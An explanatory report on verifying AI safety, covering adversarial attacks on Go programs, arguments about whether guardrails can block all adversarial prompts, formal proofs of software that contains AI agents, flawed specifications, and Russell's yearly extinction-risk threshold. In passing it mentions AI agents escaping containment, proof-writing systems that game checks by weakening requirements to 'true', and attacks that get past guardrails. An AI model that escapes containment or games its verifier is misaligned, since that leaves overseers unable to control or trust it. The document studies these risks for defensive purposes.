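The board game Go provides some of the clearest evidence that a system can be excellent on average and still easy to exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

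This opponent loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by letting it build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat KataGo fails to detect. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat superhuman programs consistently, without help from a computer.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether developers could fix the problem. They expected Go to be a favourable case because the programs play much better than people, an opponent can make only legal moves, and a program can become harder to exploit without losing ordinary playing strength. They wanted a program that avoids game-losing blunders a human would not make, and that takes a lot of computing power to beat. The second aim sets a minimum for B.

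They examined three defences:

- **Extra training positions:** KataGo's developer added positions based on the known attack to its training.
- **Repeated attack and defence:** the researchers trained an attacker, trained KataGo to resist it, and repeated this for nine rounds.
- **A different kind of network:** they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the original design was causing the mistake.

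The researchers then trained new attackers against the defended programs. "Search" in the table is the number of lines of play that the defended program simulated before each move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is superhuman when it simulates about 64 or more.

| Defence | Search | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training computation, compared with the defended program's |
|---|---|---|---|
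| Extra positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Extra positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% | – |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | Less than 5% |
| Nine rounds, with a different attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | – |

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker won 81% of its games against the program with nine rounds of training, but only 4% when that program searched 4,096 lines per move. The defended program also lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. But it didn't learn to counter the ring in general. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on it, and people find those variations no harder to deal with than the original.

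The results are good evidence that neither superhuman average performance nor training against known attacks can replace a worst-case guarantee. They are little help in judging whether proofs work, because nobody had proved anything about how these programs would play. Tseng and colleagues still think a robust Go program may be possible. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so a faster way of finding attacks would let developers train against many more.

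### A proof that guardrails must fail

Attackers have also repeatedly bypassed language models' guardrails, the rules and filters that companies add to block unacceptable requests. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, adapts a theorem about the limits of mathematics to argue that guardrails can never work perfectly. Vassilev's employer, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarises the result as showing that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts.

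Vassilev starts from three premises:

- Everything an AI system does is computation, so a prompt is a string of symbols and a guardrail is a program.
- A policy makes some prompts unacceptable. There are infinitely many of these, because anyone can make an unacceptable prompt longer by adding a harmless sentence.
- The guardrails work as a checker, which accepts a statement only if it receives a valid proof of it.

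In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list, and that is strong enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev borrows a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the lengths of computer programs:

1. Choose a large number n and consider the statement "no program of n bits or fewer outputs the prompt x".
2. There are only finitely many programs that short, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
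3. Now write a program that searches through all the unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs. It outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
4. This search program is short. It contains some fixed code and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write. If n is a billion, that is 30 bits.
5. If the search succeeded, a short program would output a prompt that no short program can output. The search therefore never succeeds, and the checker cannot prove the statement for any of these prompts.

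This is a valid way to find true statements that a checker cannot prove, provided the checker never accepts a false one. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow, because the unprovable statements are about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt. A guardrail can block the prompt without knowing that length.

A chatbot that refuses every prompt is a simple counterexample. Nobody can trick it into giving a harmful answer, even though Chaitin's theorem applies to its checker like any other. The same is true of a more useful chatbot that gives fixed answers to 100 approved questions about a shop's opening hours. Step 3 also requires a program that can identify the unacceptable prompts, and a developer who had such a program could use it as the filter.

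Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The set of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the unacceptable ones exists in principle. In practice, he points out, there are not enough resources on Earth to test every prompt that fits into a modern chatbot.

His practical concern is more convincing than the proof and does not depend on it. A filter for a general chatbot has to judge what people mean, and they can express the same intention in endless ways. He recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails whenever they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. This is adversarial predictability against attackers with limited resources, although nobody has proved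 what that limit is. NIST presents the result as a reason to monitor and update AI systems continuously instead of securing them once.

### Complexity and single decisions

Hasan makes a similar argument about individual decisions in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (April 2026), which was inspired by Vassilev's preprint. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because it has no pattern that would allow a much shorter program.

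Hasan combines an input, the system's output and the policy into one string x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies with the policy. He assumes that compliant cases make up at least a fixed fraction of all strings of certain lengths. Very few strings have short descriptions, so some compliant cases must be highly complex.

He then takes any proof system that proves only true statements and shows that, once n is large enough, it cannot prove any statement of the form

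P(x) and K(x) > n

The proof uses the same search. If such a proof existed, a program could look through all proofs, find this one and print x. That program would need some fixed number of bits c, plus roughly log₂ n bits for the number n. This would give

n < K(x) ≤ c + (a small multiple of log₂ n)

which is impossible for large n. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a certain complexity.

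But the theorem is about the combined statement "P(x) and K(x) > n". Chaitin had already shown that K(x) > n has no proof for large n, so the combined statement has no proof either, even if P(x) is trivial to prove.

Suppose an invoice has a million random digits in its comment field and the agent pays $50. The digits make the case extremely complex, but a verifier only has to compare $50 with the $10,000 limit to certify that the payment is within it. Hasan's conclusion is therefore false for any policy that a program can check, because a record of the program checking x is a proof of P(x).

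Hasan recommends that a system attach a proof to each output, so that nobody has to describe all acceptable behaviour in advance. This is a good idea, and Dalrymple's gatekeeper works similarly. But Hasan's result is a strange argument for it, because if complex compliant cases really had no proof, the system would have nothing to attach in those cases.

### Rice's theorem

An older objection uses a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies this to whether an AI system always gives acceptable outputs.

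They explain the idea with a program like the ones that defeated Pérez-Acle's checkers. Suppose somebody claims to have a verifier that classifies every program correctly. An opponent writes a program that runs the verifier on the program's own code, then does something unsafe if the verdict is "safe" and behaves safely if the verdict is "unsafe". The verifier is wrong either way, so no verifier can classify every program correctly.

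A program can also be hard to classify without being designed to trick anyone. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for an exception and performs a forbidden operation only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when he wrote in November 2026. In his test, the program checked every even number up to 2,000,004 without a violation, but that doesn't rule out a violation at a larger number.

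*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that the theorem, like Turing's result, still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, proving that the payment program respects its limit doesn't require solving Goldbach's conjecture.

Tegmark and Omohundro answer doubts about feasibility by saying that a powerful AI could find the proofs. This would help with many systems, but Kang and Kim prove that any automated proof search that eventually gives up will miss proofs of infinitely many provable statements, however good the AI that guides it. A developer whose search fails can change the system until a proof is easier to find.

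*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the objection to systems that rewrite their own code. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a fixed system could be verified at one moment. But no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property that holds now will still hold after the next rewrite. He concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

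This is too strong. Suppose an AI agent can rewrite itself freely but can send money only through a payment program that it cannot alter. Even if the agent's behaviour changes every day, the program's spending limit will still hold. Gumbau Mezquita regards such containment as a sacrifice, because the whole system can no longer change in arbitrary ways. Many users would happily make that sacrifice for a payment agent, but it would be harder to accept for an AI system that is supposed to redesign everything around it.

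### Designing for proof

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that no verifier can combine all three of these properties: always being right, certifying every safe system, and being fast enough to use. If engineers give up the second, their verifier will reject some safe systems, but any system it accepts will be safe under the stated assumptions.

According to Pérez-Acle, the exact requirement for such a gatekeeper is a rule it can check that admits every program it must allow and no forbidden one. It can accept or reject any other safe program. Linux already does something similar with certain small extension programs, loading only those it can prove safe.

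A crude rule can reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested one on all possible models of a tiny machine. The rule rejected any machine that contained a forbidden operation, even one the machine would never reach. It accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. A similar rule for protecting a secret banned all publication, and the share of safe machines it accepted fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. A developer who wants a more useful system therefore needs a more detailed rule or a system that is easier to analyse.

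Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems from components and operations already proved safe, with a guarantee that the system always stops. They also describe pairing an unproved model with a separate program that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a safe default answer. The safety guarantee then covers every input the model can receive, provided the model always finishes. However, the check makes the system slower, and the system sometimes gives a useless answer.

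The judging program still needs a formal definition of an acceptable output. It also checks outputs one at a time, but an agent acts in a loop and can cause harm through a series of steps that are each acceptable.

For people who write safety requirements, Pérez-Acle suggests three options:

- **Require a visible event.** If a program must publish a signed record before it acts, an observer can confirm that it did, and nothing the program does later can undo this. Nobody can confirm a ban in the same way.
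- **Accept a cautious rule** that rejects some safe programs.
- **Enforce the requirement while the program runs,** by blocking a forbidden operation when the program attempts it.

He also shows why a clever check beforehand cannot always replace the third option. With a time limit, a checker can settle every case by running the program until the limit. But any checker that is always right must take about that long on at least one program.

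Tests of AI agents support restricting what a system can do. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that the strongest defences against malicious instructions limited where an agent's data could come from, rather than relying on recognising malicious text.

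## Proving the software around the model

Ordinary software enforces most of the limits on an AI agent. An operating system isolates the agent from other programs, a filter controls its network traffic, and the payment program checks its payments. Proofs can rule out many flaws like the ones that let OpenAI's agents escape in July 2026, and AI has recently made such proofs much cheaper to produce.

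### Why ordinary code is easier to verify

A programming language has fixed rules for what each instruction does, and a programmer writes each instruction for a reason. That is why the proof about the payment program could rely on a single comparison with the limit. Much ordinary software also has a job that can be stated exactly. A decompression program must restore the original file, and an operating system must not let one program read another's memory without permission.

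Tegmark and Omohundro point out that programmers split large programs into functions, which engineers can verify one at a time. This makes proofs much easier to find. Suppose each step of a proof offers two choices. A search for a 40-step proof may have to try 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion. If the proof splits into two separate halves of 20 steps, the search covers at most 2 × 2²⁰ combinations, about two million. Neural networks rarely split into parts that can be verified separately, because most of the weights can influence every answer.

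### A short program and its proof

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) includes a task small enough to follow from start to finish. The task is to write a program that adds two binary numbers and prove it correct. Each number is a list of digits starting with the ones place, so [1, 1] means 1 + 2 = 3 and [0, 1, 1] means 2 + 4 = 6.

The specification first defines the value of a list:

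- value(empty list) = 0
- value(x followed by rest) = x + 2 × value(rest)

It then requires that, for any lists a and b of 0s and 1s, the result also contains only 0s and 1s, and

value(add(a, b)) = value(a) + value(b)

Nothing here describes how to add. One program that does the job uses the method children learn at school, with a carry c that starts at 0:

1. If both lists are empty, return the list [c].
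2. Otherwise take the first digits x and y, counting a missing digit as 0. Write x + y + c as 2q + r, where r is 0 or 1.
3. Return r, followed by the result of adding the remaining lists a′ and b′ with carry q.

The proof shows that the result always has the value value(a) + value(b) + c. If both lists are empty, the result is [c], which has the value c. Otherwise, assume that the claim holds for the shorter lists a′ and b′. The result then has the value

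r + 2(value(a′) + value(b′) + q)
= (2q + r) + 2 value(a′) + 2 value(b′)
= (x + 2 value(a′)) + (y + 2 value(b′)) + c
= value(a) + value(b) + c

By induction, this covers lists of every length, and setting c to 0 gives the specification. The sum x + y + c is at most 3, so the carry never exceeds 1 and the digits are all 0 or 1.

In Lean, the specification is a theorem with gaps where the code and the proof should go. A person or an AI system fills the gaps, and Lean's kernel checks every step. If the programmer forgets the last carry and returns an empty list in step 1, the program still adds 1 and 2 correctly and might pass a few tests, but it calculates 3 + 6 as 1. The proof fails immediately because an empty list has the value 0 and the carry may be 1.

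Other tools automate more of the work. Dafny, a programming language for verified software, uses an automatic solver to find most of the logical steps. When the solver can't find a step, the programmer has to add hints, such as a loop invariant. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) acknowledges that most developers have never learned the logic this requires.

### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

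The best-known example of how much work proofs used to take is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of a computer's memory. If the invoice agent and the payment program ran on the same computer, the kernel would have to stop the agent from overwriting the $10,000 limit.

The seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification requires for every input. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the kernel has 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took 20 person-years and is 200,000 lines long. That is about two lines of verified code per person per working day. At that rate, verifying the Linux kernel, which has more than 30 million lines, would take about 70,000 person-years.

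Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change these economics, since a model can keep trying until the checker accepts its proof.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem showed that formally verifying software takes much less work than it used to. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each test uses a small program, called an entry point, to pass the input to part of a library.

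Anthropic turned these tests into theorems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for each of the 239 entry points, the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (an assertion is a check that a programmer writes into the code). There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, far too many to test.

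The kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks. The proofs are 180 million lines long (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), about 900 times the length of the seL4 proof.

But the two projects proved very different things. The seL4 proof covers everything the kernel's specification requires, whereas an image library that turned every photograph into a black square could still pass Anthropic's no-crash test. The guarantee also has several other limits:

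- It covers only the parts of a library that the entry points use.
- It applies to programs that run as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory. Many real programs run several threads at once, and mistakes in how they share memory are a common source of bugs.
- It assumes that the mathematical models of Linux and of the processor are accurate. The processor is a RISC-V design, while most laptops and servers use other kinds.
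- Claude had to patch bugs in some libraries first. A proof about a patched library doesn't protect anyone who still runs the old version.

Even so, the proofs would help contain an AI agent. Attackers often take over programs through memory errors, so ruling out these errors would remove a common way for the agent to escape.

They are less useful against logic bugs, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that these bugs rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect. If the payment program paid the same invoice twice, for example, it wouldn't crash, so a no-crash proof would not reveal the mistake.

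A Google DeepMind project went further. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that AI agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. This is much closer to proving that the software does its job. However, EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library.

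Both projects examined compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs, so a compiler bug can't invalidate their proofs. The security company Zellic is extending this approach to x86, the type of processor in most servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers the entire run of a Linux program on an x86 processor. Leip believes it is the first such proof to be published. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V, but a proof about it applies to many more of the computers on which companies run AI agents.

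### Writing new code to a specification

Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries were mostly about code that already existed. In vericoding, by contrast, an AI system receives only a formal specification and has to write both the code and its proof. Bursuc and his colleagues collected 12,504 specifications, including the addition task, and tried nine language models on most of them. The models usually had five attempts at each task and received the checker's error messages after a failure.

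| Language | How it works | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | An automatic solver finds most of the steps | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | An automatic solver, but the proof must also handle the limits of machine numbers | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | The author supplies the steps | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Tasks about very large numbers, such as the addition task, were among the hardest. In Dafny, 48.4% of them were solved by at least one model, compared with 12.9% in Lean and 4.8% in Verus.

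Bursuc and colleagues also used an older set of 782 Dafny tasks, in which the code is already written and the model only has to supply the hints for a proof. They report an improvement from 68% to 96% in just over a year, but the 96% combines results from several models. The best single model reached 89%.

These 2025 results are a baseline. Most of the tasks take fewer than 100 lines of code, and the models did worse as their solutions got longer. A year later, AI systems were proving properties of whole compiled programs, so current models would probably score much higher.

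On one group of tasks, adding a description in ordinary English to the formal specification made no significant difference. The models can evidently work from the specification alone. This matters more for safety than the scores do, because a mistake in the specification may end up in the code even when the English description is right.

### Code in place of a network

If AI can write verified code, developers may be able to follow Tegmark and Omohundro's plan and deploy that code instead of a neural network. People would write the specification, with help from AI, and the network would stay in the laboratory. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the code to perform as well as the network. They think the advantage of neural networks is in learning, because an algorithm can improve the weights a little at a time, which is hard to do with ordinary code, and that code can carry out a good method once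 the network has found it. They compare this to scientists, who can watch objects fall and then write down a formula for the motion.

This is plausible when the method is short. If a network has learned to sort a spreadsheet, an AI system could replace it with a standard sorting program. The specification is easy to write because the output only has to be in order and contain the same entries as the input. Data compression, machine controllers and computer access control are also good candidates. Tegmark and Omohundro note that it is easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but a system that let in an attacker with a stolen password would still meet that specification.

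The approach works for only some of the invoices the agent handles. A verified program can read invoices that arrive as electronic files with the amount in a labelled field. Others are photographs of crumpled paper with handwritten figures, and no program can be proved to read those correctly because nobody can define, in terms of pixels, which marks count as a 7.

A developer could copy the network's multiplications and additions into an ordinary program that gives the same answers, but proofs about it would be no easier because the code would still contain millions of weights. The proposal therefore depends on finding a much simpler method in the network, and nobody knows whether one exists for most of what a language model does. Using language well depends on a vast number of facts, exceptions and shades of meaning, which may have no short description.

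Judgement is even harder to specify, because there may be no agreed answer. Two experienced accountants could disagree about whether to pay a supplier in full after a late delivery with a believable excuse. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) compares software to a car. The engine has a well-defined job, as a database does, but there is no formula for a good seat, or for the parts of a program that people deal with directly. Most conversations with a chatbot are also hard to capture in a formula.

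Developers can still divide the work between a neural network and verified code. The network could read a photographed invoice, and the verified code could compare the result with the purchase order and the supplier's known bank account before paying. The network will sometimes misread a figure, but these checks limit the damage. This is a simple form of Dalrymple's gatekeeper.

### Wrong and empty specifications

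When proofs are easy to produce, the specification matters more. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck is now writing the specification and choosing the right model and assumptions.

A specification can be too weak. If it requires only that a sorting program return a list in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The compression program that Gopinathan's agent attacked has a better specification, but one of its main theorems has a similar gap. The theorem, described on kirancodes.me, guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte gives back the original. A pair of programs that left the data unchanged would meet this requirement without saving any space.

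A specification can also be empty, meaning it applies to no case. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from Cornish and colleagues, who asked an AI tool to translate into Lean the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The tool declared x to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false statement became provable.

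The same thing could happen with a safety requirement. A developer might prove that an agent never opens a network connection while it is in safe mode. If a bug prevents the agent from ever entering safe mode, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't make the agent any safer.

A third problem is that an AI system can prove something about its own description of a program rather than the program itself. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses a method called Raft to keep copies of its data in agreement. Claude returned more or less the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. According to Tolmach and Klaus, it passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for matching the real code. Proofs about compiled code avoid this problem because they start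 from the program itself.

Formal specifications often fail to capture what was intended. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent that translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Its translations were formally acceptable in 89.5% of cases but faithful to the original in only 60.5%. When Bursuc and his colleagues inspected a sample of successful vericoding solutions, they found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

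Asking a second AI system to review the specification helps only partly. In one of the studies that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of this step. That is realistic for the addition task, whose specification fits in a few lines, but much harder for software that contains an AI agent, because the reviewers would also have to understand the models of the processor and the operating system.

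There may also be too few reviewers. Keles points out that people used to trust projects like seL4 partly because experts had staked years of work and their reputations on them, and other experts had examined the results. He guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold. He would like people to list which properties they have proved and what they are trusting, rather than use that phrase on its own.

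Some checks are easy enough to run on every specification. A developer can look for one example that satisfies all the conditions, which would have exposed the impossible equation. The developer can also test the specification on deliberately broken programs, such as the sorter that returns an empty list, to see whether it rejects them. If the proof is about a model of the program, Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the model and the program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results.

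It also helps to stop the AI system that writes the proof from changing the specification. Bursuc and colleagues screened every solution for tricks such as replacing the requirement with "true", which any program satisfies, or telling the checker to assume something false. But this screening can't detect a requirement that the specification's writers left out.

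## The one-in-100-million threshold: where it comes from and whether it is the right level

A proof can rule out a payment above $10,000 or a memory error in an image library. Nobody knows how to rule out human extinction this way, so a rule about extinction has to set the highest probability society will accept. The best-known figure is Stuart Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year.

With about 8.2 billion people alive, that limit allows an average of about 80 deaths a year. The average is a little misleading, because in almost every year nobody would die, and in one year everybody would. Over a century the limit adds up to

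1 − (1 − 0.00000001)^100 ≈ 0.000001

or one in a million. Road accidents kill roughly 1.2 million people a year, so a person's yearly risk of dying on the road is about 15,000 times higher than the limit.

### One number, several justifications

Russell has kept much the same threshold but changed his reasons for it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which graded eight AI companies, found that none had presented an explicit plan for controlling smarter-than-human AI. Russell, who was on the review panel, commented that he wanted proof that the companies could reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in 100 million, which he said was in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors.

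On 2 December 2025, Stuart Russell gave sworn pretrial testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case*, his role was to describe the pressures on companies racing to build AGI, not to assess OpenAI's safety policies. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his answer when asked whether science offers a reliable way to put a percentage on the extinction risk. Instead of giving an estimate, Russell said the risk should be no worse than the background risk from "asteroids and so on". He thought the level that humanity would accept as reasonable was close to one in 100 million per year, but in the quoted answer he mentions no survey to support this claim about public opinion.

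He reasoned differently in a late 2025 interview, which Whitworth published as *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. He argued that if people accept a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be even lower. He used a different meltdown figure in a Munich talk that Koch describes in *Germansplaining*. In January, he told Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable level for extinction would presumably be zero.

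| Occasion | Event | Highest acceptable yearly risk | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety Index* | Loss of control | 1 in 100 million | Nuclear reactor requirements |
| Deposition | Extinction | Close to 1 in 100 million | Asteroids and other background risks |
| Interview with Whitworth | Extinction | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | A meltdown limit of 1 in 10 million |
| Munich talk | Extinction, after a discussion of losing control | 1 in 100 million | Asteroids, and a meltdown limit of 1 in a million |
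| Interview with Handelsblatt | Extinction | Presumably zero | None |

No regulator could apply a limit of exactly zero, because evidence about the physical world can never show that a probability is zero. Russell may regard one in 100 million as the nearest usable substitute. The different justifications for the figure suggest that it is a rough order of magnitude, not a calculated value.

### Losing control and dying out

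Loss of control and extinction are different events. Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, quotes Russell's description of loss of control as the point after which "we no longer have a say in what happens". That might lead to cyberattacks on infrastructure or, at worst, extinction. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, also separates the two. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him as expecting people to lose control of a superintelligence permanently unless researchers get better at alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. He says only that most people "could" then die.

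The two probabilities are related as follows:

Pr[extinction through loss of control] = Pr[loss of control] × Pr[extinction, given loss of control]

If losing control led to extinction in one case out of two, a limit on extinction risk would be nearly as strict as the same limit on loss-of-control risk. If it led to extinction in one case out of 100, an extinction limit of one in 100 million per year would permit a yearly loss-of-control risk of one in a million. A limit on losing control also wouldn't cover some routes to extinction, such as a virus that a terrorist designs with an AI system that obeys every instruction.

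The definition of "loss of control" makes an even bigger difference. If the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 counts, the yearly probability is close to one and the industry has already exceeded the limit. If only a permanent loss counts, the incident is only a warning.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes a similar complaint about the whole debate. Ordinary risk analysis multiplies the probability of a hazard by the value of what it threatens and by how vulnerable that is. Benthall thinks "AI" is too vague to be the hazard, and he asks which outcomes count as similarly bad to extinction. An auditor would have to ask the same question before estimating the risk. Russell told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, which is a sensible way to deal with part of this problem.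 Extinction, permanent loss of control and a temporary escape would then each have their own limit.

### What the nuclear regulator asks for

Russell has used two meltdown figures, one in a million and one in ten million per year, and neither is the US regulator's goal for meltdowns. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, published its safety goals in 1986. Several numbers belong to that policy or grew out of it:

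- **Damage to the reactor core:** at most one in 10,000 per reactor per year. The NRC treats this as a subsidiary goal.
- **A large release of radioactive material:** at most one in a million per reactor per year. NRC (1998) records that the policy only proposed this guideline "for further study". The staff later found it stricter than the main safety goals and recommended that the commission stop trying to define a large release.
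- **Sudden death of a person living near the plant:** at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, which comes to about one in two million per year.

*Affirmative safety* and the Future of Life Institute therefore differ by a factor of 100 because one uses the core-damage goal and the other uses a number that matches the guideline for a large release. Core damage doesn't always lead to a large release. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half of the core melted, but little radiation escaped.

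These are also goals, not conditions for a licence. NRC policy is that staff should not base decisions about individual plants on them, and in 2000 the NRC declined to make preventing core damage a safety goal in its own right. The legal standard is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", which the commission has met mainly through detailed technical rules, as the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) explains. Oversight may also loosen. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) reports unprecedented pressure on nuclear regulators to reconsider established rules, partly because AI companies say they urgently need more electricity. If a limit for AI simply copied nuclear practice, the AI industry's own demand for electricity could weaken it.

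Another difficulty is that the nuclear numbers apply to one reactor, whereas Russell's applies to the whole world. About 440 power reactors operate worldwide. If each had a one-in-ten-million chance of melting down each year, the yearly chance of a meltdown somewhere would be about one in 23,000. The actual rate per reactor has been much higher than one in ten million, with at least five power-reactor cores melting in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one every 4,000 reactor-years.

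A limit for AI also has to specify whether it applies to each company or to all of them together. If ten companies each caused a one-in-100-million risk, the total would be one in ten million, ten times what Russell would allow. A regulator would have to divide the permitted risk among the companies, and might have to refuse a safe new company because the others had already used the full allowance.

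Russell's interview with Whitworth suggests that the limit for extinction risk should be 10 to 100 times lower than the limit for a meltdown. In 2005 a group of UN agencies and governments projected that Chernobyl would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most heavily irradiated people. Extinction would kill about two million times as many. If the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, a meltdown limit of one in ten million would lead to an extinction limit of about one in 20 trillion. By this reasoning, Russell's threshold is far too lenient.

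For the risk to each person, however, Russell's threshold is stricter than the NRC's goal for people near a plant, which allows a risk about 50 times higher. So "in line with nuclear reactor requirements" could support a limit much stricter than Russell's or a looser one, depending on which requirement is used.

### A million times too high

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If the risk were the same every year, a yearly probability h would have to satisfy

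1 − (1 − h)^10 = 0.10

which gives h ≈ 0.0105, or about 1% a year. That is a million times the threshold.

Spreading the 10% risk evenly over the decade is a simplification. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low but worries about future systems that can improve themselves. If the whole 10% fell in the last three years, the annual risk would be close to zero before those years and about 3.5% during them.

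Comparing risk estimates with the limit can be misleading if they cover different time periods. In Munich, Russell compared company leaders' estimates of about a one-in-ten chance of extinction with his limit and concluded that the industry was off by a factor of ten million. But the limit is for a single year, while the estimates are for extinction ever happening, or happening within some unstated period. In his interview with Whitworth, he gave a factor of 100,000 to a million, which fits a 10% risk spread over a century at the low end and a decade at the high end.

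Hubinger's estimate is higher than some and lower than others. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has said 10–20%. A survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers found a median of 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 25%, but for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

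These numbers are estimates, not measurements. Axios notes that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. But the estimates are so far above Russell's limit that they matter even if they are inaccurate. If Hubinger's were 1,000 times too high, the risk would still be 1,000 times the limit. Whether anyone could show that a real system meets the limit is a separate and harder problem.

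### Asteroids, volcanoes and the first atomic bomb

The comparison with asteroids fits the threshold better than the nuclear one does. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one-in-a-million chance that an asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe in the next century. This is one in 100 million per year, exactly Russell's figure. (An existential catastrophe, in Ord's sense, includes a permanent collapse as well as extinction.)

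Asteroids are only a small part of the natural risk. Ord puts the total from all natural causes at about one in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year, mostly from supervolcanoes. Russell told the lawyers "asteroids and so on", and if "and so on" includes supervolcanoes, the limit could be 100 times higher.

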